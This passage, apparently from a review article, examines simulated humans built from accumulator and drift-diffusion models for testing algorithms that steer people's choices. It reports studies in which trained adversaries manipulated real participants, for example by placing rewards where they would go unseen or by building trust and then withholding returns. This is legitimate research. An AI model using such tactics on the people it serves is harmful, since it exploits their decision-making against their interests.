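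Because of noise, the counts are only a rough guide to any single interaction. At each step, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 for each total and 0.42 for the difference between them, slightly more than the push itself. In the balanced setting, seven steps of noise alone give the lead a standard deviation of about 1.1, or nearly three pushes. A reversal that would take seven pushes without noise may easily come several pushes earlier or later.

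The floor also makes the noise push option 2 upward on average when it is at or near zero, because the model discards most of a downward fluctuation but keeps an upward one. Option 2 therefore tends to rise slightly before option 1 has fallen far enough for it to do so without noise, and the reversal tends to happen earlier.

The inhibition affects how often option 2 is above zero while the machine is still showing option 1. This happens on only about 0.8 percent of steps under the original values, but on at least 25 percent under the swapped ones. A simulated human with the original values therefore hardly ever wavers between two options once it has settled on one.

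### Early pressure or late pressure

Suppose two algorithms are both meant to make the simulated human choose option 1 at the last of 20 steps. One shows option 1 for the first 12 steps and option 2 for the last 8. The other shows option 2 for the first 12 and option 1 for the last 8. Without noise, the algorithm that starts with option 1 succeeds under the original values, because 8 steps of option 2 are too few to undo 12 steps of option 1. Under the balanced and swapped values it fails, and the algorithm that ends with option 1 succeeds. An experimenter who tried only one set of values would report a clear winner, though another set would reverse the result.

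To control the final choice, a machine has to use the last 10 of the 20 steps under the original values, the last 6 under the balanced values and the last 4 under the swapped values. Early pressure is more useful under the original values because it forces a rival to start sooner. Under the swapped values, a machine can do nothing for most of the interaction and act just before the choice that matters.

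The machine's goal also matters. If the goal is to get as many choices of option 1 as possible, pushing for it early works better than pushing late in all three settings, because an early preference persists after the machine stops supporting it. Ten pushes for option 1 followed by ten for option 2 produce 19 choices of option 1 under the original values, 15 under the balanced values and 13 under the swapped ones. The reverse order produces 1, 5 and 7.

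The values can also determine whether planning helps. In the task that Zheng and de Veciana describe, the simulated human should avoid option 1 for four steps and return to it on the fifth. Under the original values, a machine can achieve this perfectly the first time by showing option 2 twice and then option 1 three times. The simulated human keeps choosing option 2 at steps 3 and 4, because option 2 is still ahead, and switches to option 1 at step 5.

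No schedule does this reliably under the other two sets of values. With them, the schedule that works under the original values makes the simulated human switch a step too early, so it gets four of the five steps right. A machine that shows option 2 every time also gets four right, without planning. An algorithm that can look several steps ahead would therefore beat a simple one in the original setting and tie with it in the other two, at least over these five steps and without noise.

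### How the simulated human differs from the psychological model

Zheng and de Veciana apply equations for one brief decision to a long series of choices. With steps of 0.01 seconds, the leak would match the one in the earlier worked example, but a 20-step interaction would last only a fifth of a second. A search engine that shows an advertisement and waits for a response needs far longer steps, and the laboratory data provide no evidence that the same leak would apply to them.

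Some evidence suggests that activity left over from one decision affects the next, but this effect fades quickly. Bonaiuto, de Berker and Bestmann (2016), in *Response repetition biases in human perceptual decisions are explained by activity decay*, had 24 people judge the direction of moving dots, with a gap of either 1.5 or 5 seconds between trials. People tended to repeat their previous choice on difficult trials after the short gap, but the researchers could not detect this tendency after the long one.

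Bonaiuto and colleagues explain the result with a more detailed model of competing groups of neurons, whose activity hadn't fully died down when the next trial began. When they removed the competition, the bias disappeared, because leftover activity then favoured both options about equally. This supports carrying the totals forward in a competitive model, but only over a second or two. In the original simulated human, an unopposed total takes between six and seven steps to fall by half. People remember advertisements for longer than five seconds, probably through other kinds of memory, which need not follow these equations.

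Other research casts doubt on whether the past acts as a leftover total at all. Urai, de Gee and colleagues (2019), in *Choice history biases subsequent evidence accumulation*, fitted decision models to human choices from several tasks and more than one sense. They found that people's previous choices changed how they accumulated the next evidence, whereas the usual assumption is that previous choices only give one option a head start. In the simulated human, the past can matter only through a head start, and the simulated human's own choices don't contribute to it.

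Within a single decision, by contrast, people sometimes lose very little of the evidence. *Perceptual glimpses are locally accumulated and globally maintained at distinct processing levels* reports an experiment in which people saw two pulses of motion separated by a gap. The first pulse influenced their choices more than the second, but their accuracy did not generally fall when the gap was longer, so there was no sign of leak. This makes it hard to defend using a single leak rate for both the evidence within a decision and the traces of earlier decisions.

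The simulated human also has no threshold, so it answers at every step and has no reaction times. A machine therefore can't tell a hesitant choice from a confident one, a distinction that would help it decide whether to keep pushing. A person with a threshold might decide early and ignore everything shown afterwards, which would make early pressure more valuable than it is here.

Nobody fitted the four parameters to a person. They stay fixed throughout the interaction, so the simulated human never learns. The thirtieth advertisement adds as much as the first, whereas a real user might stop noticing the advertisements or start to distrust a machine that keeps recommending the same thing. The simulated human has no beliefs about the machine, so it can't suspect or resist a motive. It also can't get bored with a predictable machine, so the tests could show that the algorithm stays random but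 not that anyone would like it better.

### Why use it anyway?

A simulated human may not need to be realistic to test an algorithm, as long as it breaks the assumptions that make the problem easy, and this one breaks several. Its next choice depends on totals that the machine can't see, so the last action and choice aren't enough to predict it. The same push can add 0.4 to an option at the start of an interaction but nothing when a rival's total is 4. The noise prevents the machine from working out the totals exactly from its own past actions.

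The experimenter, however, knows all the rules, and so can work out how well the best possible machine would do and measure how far an algorithm falls short, as in the five-step example. This isn't possible in experiments with real people. If an algorithm can't steer a person this simple, there is little reason to expect it to steer a more complicated one.

But a test of robustness has to vary the conditions, and four fixed numbers cover only one condition. The most useful check would vary leak and inhibition separately over a wide range, including settings where leak exceeds inhibition and settings where inhibition exceeds leak. The experimenter could then report where one algorithm beats another and where the order changes. Varying only the net leak would miss the difference between 14 pushes and 7.

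The noise level should be varied too. If its standard deviation were 0.1 instead of 0.3, the first push would succeed more than 99 percent of the time, and a machine that kept track of its own actions could predict the simulated human's totals quite well. At 0.6, the first push would succeed about two thirds of the time, and careful planning would help much less.

Removing one part of the model at a time would also help. If resetting the totals to zero after every choice left the ranking unchanged, the test would provide no evidence about how well the algorithms handle memory. Removing the floor would show whether an algorithm depends on being able to undo an early mistake. Training the machine on a simulated human with one set of parameter values and testing it on one with different values would also be useful, since the machine will not know a real user's parameters in advance.

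Researchers who test recommendation systems have begun to make such comparisons. *SimRec* (2026), which trains a shopping assistant through conversations with a simulated user, replaced the language model that plays the user and kept everything else the same. One replacement raised the share of suitable products that appeared in the top 100 by 0.78 percentage points but lowered the accuracy of the top recommendation by 1.66 points, while another improved every measure. These differences are small, but an experimenter comparing two similar algorithms may be trying to detect one of the same size.

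The size of an effect can vary much more between simulators than its direction. *UserArena* (2026) tested several simulators on two ways of ranking products that a company had already compared on real shoppers. Six of them reproduced between 0.4 and 71 percent of the real difference in click rates, and two general-purpose language models overestimated it. All six favoured the same ranking method as the real shoppers, so switching among them would have changed the estimated benefit but not the conclusion about which method is better.

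Random variation can also produce an apparent winner. In *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* (2024), the best of three new models for predicting which artists people would select raised the simulated click rate by 1.15 percent, with a confidence interval from −1.71 to 4.01 percent. The researchers used simulations like this to decide which candidates to try on real users. Zheng and de Veciana compared their algorithms in only five runs, all with the same simulated human. Simulated interactions take very little computation, so they could have done thousands of runs for each combination of leak, inhibition and noise.

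## Do results obtained with simulated people hold for real people?

Results obtained with simulated people have held in part for real people in the few studies that have tested this. A machine that succeeds against simulated people has usually succeeded against real ones too, by a somewhat smaller margin. But a machine built for the wrong kind of simulated person can lose most of its advantage. The 2019 LCA experiment included no real people, so this evidence comes from studies that used other models.

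### An operator with assumed parameters

Engineers were using accumulator models in place of people well before 2019. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (Srivastava, Surana and colleagues, 2013) presents a system in which an uncrewed aircraft collects evidence from several regions and a human operator judges whether anything is wrong in each. A program sets how long the operator should study each item of evidence, combines the operator's answers over repeated visits, and sends the aircraft more often to regions that look suspicious.

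In the tests, the operator was a drift-diffusion model in a response-signal task, with a drift rate of 0.3 and noise of 1. It could spend up to 40 units of time on each item. If the operator has no prior expectation, the probability of a correct answer after a time T is the area under a standard normal curve to the left of 0.3√T, which is 83 percent after 10 units and 97 percent after 40. A problem appeared in each of four regions in turn, at times 20, 80, 140 and 200.

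A second version of the operator also got tired, slowed down when overworked or underworked, and forgot. If the aircraft stayed away from a region for long enough, the operator's belief about it drifted back to even odds. Srivastava and colleagues took these parts from earlier research, and they left out boredom because they knew of no validated model of it. But evidence for each part separately doesn't validate the combination. They assumed, for example, that fatigue lowers the drift rate and leaves the noise unchanged.

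Srivastava and colleagues call testing the system with real operators an obvious next step. They also point out that their simulated operator trusts the program completely and spends exactly the suggested time on each item, which a real operator might not do.

They chose drift-diffusion partly because other models of two-way choices reduce to it when their parameters are optimal. The LCA does so only when leak and inhibition are equal, which was not true of many people in the experiments described earlier. If a real operator's leak and inhibition differed by 0.2 per unit of time, in either direction, then by the formula given earlier the operator's accuracy could never exceed 83 percent. The program would predict errors on 3 percent of the 40-unit items, but the operator would make them on 17 percent. Most of the viewing time would also be wasted, because the last 30 units would add only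 about 3 percentage points of accuracy.

### Arithmetic under time pressure

*Modelling human logical reasoning process in dynamic environmental stress with cognitive agents* (Xu and Zhang, 2023) started from human data. Participants saw two two-digit numbers and decided whether their difference was divisible by a third number. With 61, 26 and 4, the difference is 35, which is not divisible by 4, so the answer is no. To make participants feel hurried, some trials showed a progress bar above the question that grew by one unit every second and started again after five.

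The analysis covers 36 of the 50 people recruited. It excludes six who had taken part in a pilot, five who withdrew or did not finish, and three outliers. Each person answered 300 questions a day for two days, and the dataset contains 21,157 responses. One group never saw the bar, one always saw it, one saw it on a random half of the trials, and one saw it when a hand-written rule based on the person's recent speed and accuracy triggered it.

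People in the random group became 10.5 percent faster than in their first block of trials, compared with 5.4 percent for those who always saw the bar, 3.4 percent for the rule group and 1.2 percent for those who never saw it. Only the difference between the random group and the group without a bar was statistically reliable, and each group had just seven to ten people. Accuracy did not differ noticeably between groups.

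The model of these people has several parts. A neural network first learns to do the arithmetic correctly, without training on any human answers. A second program uses the network's internal activity to predict how a person will answer each question and how long they will take without the bar. These predictions set up a drift-diffusion process. Finally, a reinforcement learning program, which learns by trial and error from rewards, processes the bar frame by frame and pushes the accumulating evidence up or down, or leaves it unchanged.

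Before the last step, the model predicted 96 percent of people's choices. But people had been told to put accuracy first, so anyone who could do the arithmetic could have predicted most of their answers. The model's predictions of reaction times were off by 37 percent on average, or about a second and a half for an answer that took four seconds. Adding the reinforcement learning program reduced this error. The version with drift-diffusion usually did better than a version without it, and trained in 4.4 minutes instead of 38.

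Xu and Zhang tested the model on responses it had not been fitted to. In most of these tests, they shuffled the trials, so the model had already been fitted to other answers from the same person, some given moments before. The hardest test left out one person entirely and fitted the model to the rest of that person's group. The version with drift-diffusion followed changes in the excluded person's reaction times more closely than the version without it.

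That is a real check of prediction, which the 2019 LCA experiment lacked, but it does not test influence. No machine used the model to decide when to show the bar, so the study does not show whether a schedule that speeds up the simulated people would speed up real ones. The rule group is a small warning, because a rule that seemed sensible to its designers sped people up less on average than showing the bar at random.

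### Simulated drivers and pedestrians

Traffic researchers need realistic simulated people because they judge whether an automated car reacted fast enough by comparing it with a reference model of a careful human driver. If the model brakes too late, a car that reacts more slowly than a person can still pass.

Bontje and colleagues report that a reference model with a fixed reaction time started braking later than human drivers did in real near-misses. An accumulator model avoids this problem because its reaction time depends on how quickly the danger develops. In many accumulator models of driving, the evidence is the rate at which the vehicle ahead appears to grow, known as looming.

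Suppose a driver brakes when the accumulated evidence reaches 1. If the car ahead slows gently and evidence arrives at 0.5 per second, the driver brakes after two seconds. If it stops abruptly and evidence arrives at 2 per second, the driver brakes after half a second. A model with a fixed reaction time of one second brakes a second too early in the gentle case and half a second too late in the abrupt one, where timing matters most. A fixed reaction time must also be measured from some starting moment, and traffic often provides no clear one. If the model measures it from when the danger becomes obvious, a real driver who has been gathering weaker evidence may already be about to brake by then.

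Waymo, which runs automated cars, uses an accumulator-based model as its standard for how a human would avoid a collision. There is less direct evidence for such models than this might suggest. Two studies of real crashes and near-crashes found that drivers' reaction times depended on how fast the situation became critical, as an accumulator predicts. But neither study fitted an accumulator to data from those drivers, and one fitted its accumulator only to reaction times generated by a statistical model.

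Of the 28 publications in the review, ten tested a fitted accumulator on new observations, a new dataset or a condition left out of the fitting. The results of the comparisons are mixed:

- A collision-avoidance model largely matched data from a new type of intersection without any retuning. When its developers removed the accumulation, it reacted much faster than people do.
- An accumulator model of pedestrians, reused on new data without refitting, matched the data in fewer conditions than a simpler model in which people respond once a momentary cue is strong enough.
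- A statistical regression predicted drivers' braking times better than an accumulator did, although the accumulator did better than models in which people brake at a fixed level of looming.
- An early model braked at the right time behind slowing cars but too early behind stationary ones.

Five of seven comparisons favoured accumulation over a fixed threshold on momentary evidence, but some of these comparisons share data or authors. Bontje and colleagues disclose that at least one of them also worked on 23 of the 28 publications they reviewed. Half of the publications fitted one set of parameters to everyone's data together, and those parameters may not describe any individual driver.

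The driver model *Akkumula* learned individual differences from 256 trips that 25 people drove on a test track. Each driver had to turn right across the path of a remote-controlled e-scooter. The model has about 10,000 parameters, and it predicted braking, accelerating and steering nearly as well for a driver left out of the training as for the others. But the developer also used this driver's data to decide which version of the model to keep, so this was not a fully independent test. The junction and the e-scooter were also the same for everyone. Even in these conditions, the model smoothed out the way people repeatedly press and release the accelerator.

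### A guessing game against real and simulated players

The most direct test of whether a result carries over is to run the same machine against both simulated and real people. Tian, Li and colleagues did this in *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (2019), using a game in which the machine hides a treasure on the left or right and the person guesses where. The person gains a coin for a correct guess and loses one for a wrong guess. Someone who guesses at random will break even on average, whatever the machine does, but people are bad at guessing at random.

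The machine models people as reasoning about their opponent to a certain depth. At the shallowest level, the person expects the machine to repeat its last choice, and so guesses that side. One level deeper, the person expects the machine to avoid the side they just guessed, and so switches to the other side. Deeper levels produce two more patterns before the patterns repeat. In the machine's model, people follow their current pattern about 95 percent of the time and may change level after a win or a loss. After each round, the machine updates its estimates of these tendencies for the person it is playing.

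Thirty volunteers each played 150 rounds against this machine and another 150 against one that chose at random, without knowing that there were two machines. The learning machine beat 27 of the 30, and its average winnings kept growing throughout the game. The random machine's winnings stayed close to zero.

Tian and colleagues then ran the learning machine against "fake humans", programs that exactly followed the machine's assumptions about people. Each program had a different tendency to change level, which the machine had to learn during play. The machine's winnings grew only slightly faster than they did against real people.

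The two results are encouragingly close, but this does not show that people reason in levels. The machine's winnings depend only on how predictable its opponent is, and a person can be just as predictable through a simple habit, such as switching sides after a loss. In the 1950s, D. W. Hagelbarger built a machine that searched for such habits without any theory of reasoning levels, and it won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds, or 53 percent. The predictability of the fake humans also depended on how their tendencies were chosen. Tian and colleagues drew the tendencies evenly between 0 and 1, and a different range would have made the fake humans easier or harder to beat.

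This machine also kept learning about each real opponent, an advantage that the LCA tests could not measure. Inaccurate initial assumptions about people matter less if the machine can correct them within 150 rounds.

### An adversary trained on a model of people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested something closer to the situation that Zheng and de Veciana had in mind, a machine that steers a person over a long series of choices. Their method has four steps:

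1. Record people doing a task with no one trying to influence them.
2. Train a small neural network to predict each person's next choice from their earlier choices and what followed. This network is the simulated person.
3. Train a second program, the adversary, to steer the simulated person towards a goal.
4. Run the adversary against new people, while the network keeps track of each person's history.

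In one task, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw whether their choice had earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary set which squares would give a reward. Its goal was to get people to choose one particular square, the target, as often as possible. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task, so it could not reward the target every time.

The adversary got around this rule by rewarding the target when the person was likely to choose it, and the other square when the person was unlikely to choose that one, so most of the other square's rewards went unseen. It also exploited individual habits. Some simulated people tended to return to the target after the other square gave no reward, and the adversary placed a reward on the other square just as they returned.

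The table shows how often the target was chosen. A person with no preference would choose it half the time. Q-learning is the reward-learning method described earlier, used here as a simulated person.

| Adversary trained against | Tested against | Target chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Network fitted to 484 people | The same network | 76.4% |
| Network fitted to 484 people | 157 new people | 70% |
| Network fitted to Q-learners | Q-learners | 73.4% |
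| Network fitted to 484 people | Q-learners | 55.2% |
| Network fitted to Q-learners | Network fitted to people | 58.1% |

With real people, the adversary's effect was 20 percentage points above an even split, about three quarters of the 26.4 points it achieved in simulation. The last two rows matter more to anyone who trains a machine on an assumed model. An adversary trained on Q-learners moved the simulated people by only 8 points, less than a third of what the properly trained adversary achieved. Q-learning is a respectable model of how people learn from rewards, but it was a poor substitute in this task.

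The difference between 76.4 and 70 percent has at least two possible causes. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the 157 new people may have differed from the 484 whose data trained the network. They also discuss a problem that affects any machine of this kind. The network learned from people whom nobody was manipulating, but a successful adversary pushes people into situations that rarely occur without one, so the network has little data on how people behave there. They used networks with at most ten units to limit this problem. They propose adding the new data to the old, retraining the network and repeating the process, much as AREA does when it records new interactions under each new policy. They expect this process to converge in many cases but have not shown that it does.

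In another task, 90 percent of the trials called for pressing a key and the rest for not pressing it. The adversary could only reorder the trials, and it received no information about the person's responses. People made 11.7 errors on average over 350 trials, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The network had learned from data on 770 people that errors on the rare trials become more common later in the task, so the adversary put more of the rare trials towards the end. The analysis excluded anyone with 32 or more errors, so the result applies to reasonably attentive people.

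The last task was a ten-round investment game. In each round, the person received 20 units and could give some of them to the adversary. The amount given tripled, and the adversary chose how much to return. One version of the adversary was designed to earn as much as possible. It returned a lot in the early rounds to build trust, then sharply less, and nothing in the last round. Another version was designed to equalize the two sides' total earnings. In tests on 209 and 155 new people, each version achieved its goal better than a partner that repaid at random, though slightly less well than in the simulations.

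The three tasks differ considerably. In the two with a direct comparison to the simulation, the adversary did somewhat worse with real people. However, each network had learned from hundreds of people doing the same task. The LCA experiment used four assumed numbers instead of such data, so there is no reason to expect its results to carry over to real people equally well.

### What reaction times add to choices

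These adversaries and the guessing machine used only information from people's choices. Accumulator models suggest that a machine could learn more by also timing the answers. Gopnarayan, Aru and Gluth (2023), in *From DDMs to DNNs*, argue that AI systems should do this because a quick answer usually means that the person found one option clearly better, an inference people already make about one another. They propose training neural networks on reaction times and eye movements as well as choices, but they did not test this.

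The drift-diffusion formulas show when the decision time is useful to know. In the table, the drift rate measures how strongly someone prefers one option, the noise is 1 and the bounds are at 1 and −1.

| Drift rate | Chooses the preferred option | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% (no preference) | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.99 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |

Choices are much more useful for telling weak preferences apart than strong ones. If someone with a drift rate of 2 faces the same choice 20 times, all 20 answers will agree in about 70 percent of cases. With a drift rate of 3, they will agree in about 95 percent. Twenty unanimous answers are therefore little help in telling the two drift rates apart, but the average response times differ by nearly a third. For weak preferences, choices are more useful than response times, which hardly change between drift rates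 of 0 and 0.2. Response times alone also can't show which option the person preferred.

Several recent papers use response times to learn about people's preferences. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses them to help a machine learn what a person likes by repeatedly offering a choice. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) applies them to choices between sooner and later rewards, where including them led to accurate predictions and changed the estimates of people's preferences. It also notes that many older experiments recorded time stamps, so researchers can recover response times that nobody planned to analyse. *ResponseRank* (2025) treats faster answers as a sign of a stronger preference when training a reward model, a program that learns to score an AI system's outputs the way people would.

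Response times may be most useful when the answers come from many people with different preferences, as they usually do when people rate the outputs of AI systems. Suppose one rater strongly prefers answer A, with a drift rate of 3, and two raters mildly prefer answer B, with a drift rate of 0.5 each. On average they choose A 51 percent of the time. Treating them as a single person would give a drift rate of only 0.02, as if the two answers were almost equally good. But the average of the three drift rates is 0.67 in favour of A. The response times contain the missing information about how strong each preference is, since the strong rater takes 0.33 units of time on average and the mild raters take 0.92.

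*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses response times to estimate this average when the answers are not labelled by person. Averaging the strengths is a moral as well as a statistical choice, because it lets one person's strong preference outweigh two people's mild ones.

It also makes the result sensitive to differences in caution. A hasty rater with bounds at 0.5 and a mild preference (a drift rate of 0.5) takes 0.24 time units on average. A rater with bounds at 1 would need a drift rate of about 4 to be that fast. If the hasty rater gives many answers, the haste can be detected because only 62 percent of them will favour the preferred option, but this check is impossible with one answer per rater.

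### Why this work uses drift-diffusion

Most of this research could in principle use the LCA, but drift-diffusion is much more convenient. Its formulas give the probability of each choice and the mean decision time directly, so a program can fit its estimates to a large set of comparisons without simulating anything. With the LCA, researchers have to simulate many trials for each set of parameter values they try. Drift-diffusion also allows stronger guarantees. The 2025 general framework includes a proof that its estimates improve quickly, at a rate of 1/n for n observations, when people follow the drift-diffusion model.

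Another attraction is that drift-diffusion fits the methods already in use. Most systems that learn from human comparisons assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of choosing option 1 depends only on the difference between the values of the two options, r1 and r2:

P(option 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r1 − r2)))

The drift-diffusion formula for choices has exactly the Bradley–Terry form, with r1 − r2 equal to 2Az/σ². *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) points out that its version of drift-diffusion reduces to Bradley–Terry if one ignores response times. Researchers can therefore add response times to an existing system without changing what it assumes about choices.

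Drift-diffusion with constant noise and bounds is convenient, but it assumes that differences in speed come only from the difference between the options. In the earlier LCA example, adding 2 to both inputs cut the noise-free decision time from 0.32 to 0.175 seconds, although the difference between the inputs stayed the same. A program that assumed drift-diffusion would infer from the faster decision that the preference was about 1.8 times as strong. It would make the same kind of mistake with a person who chose quickly between two excellent answers and slowly between two poor ones. The effect is much smaller in real data, such as those that Pirrone and colleagues reanalysed, but the error would always be in the same direction, so collecting more answers would not remove it.

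### Simulated people without an accumulator

The simplest simulated person is a program that chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula. It is noisy but has no memory, so it always chooses between the same two options with the same probabilities, whatever happened before. That may be good enough for testing a system that only has to learn which answers people prefer on average, but it is useless for testing a machine that tries to change people's choices over time. In the task with the two squares, the adversary's rewards would have no effect on such a program. A machine could at least influence an LCA whose totals carry over from one choice to the next.

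At the other extreme, a researcher can ask a language model to play a shopper or a voter in almost any task that can be put into words, without estimating any parameters. But language models are hard to check, because good answers in one task don't guarantee good answers in another. Even within one task, they can get the direction of an effect right and its size wrong, as the two general-purpose language models did in the *UserArena* comparison described earlier.

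Language models also do not reproduce human reaction times. The time a model takes to answer depends on the computer it runs on and the number of words it generates. A researcher who needs realistic reaction times would have to add a separate model of them, and an accumulator is an obvious candidate.
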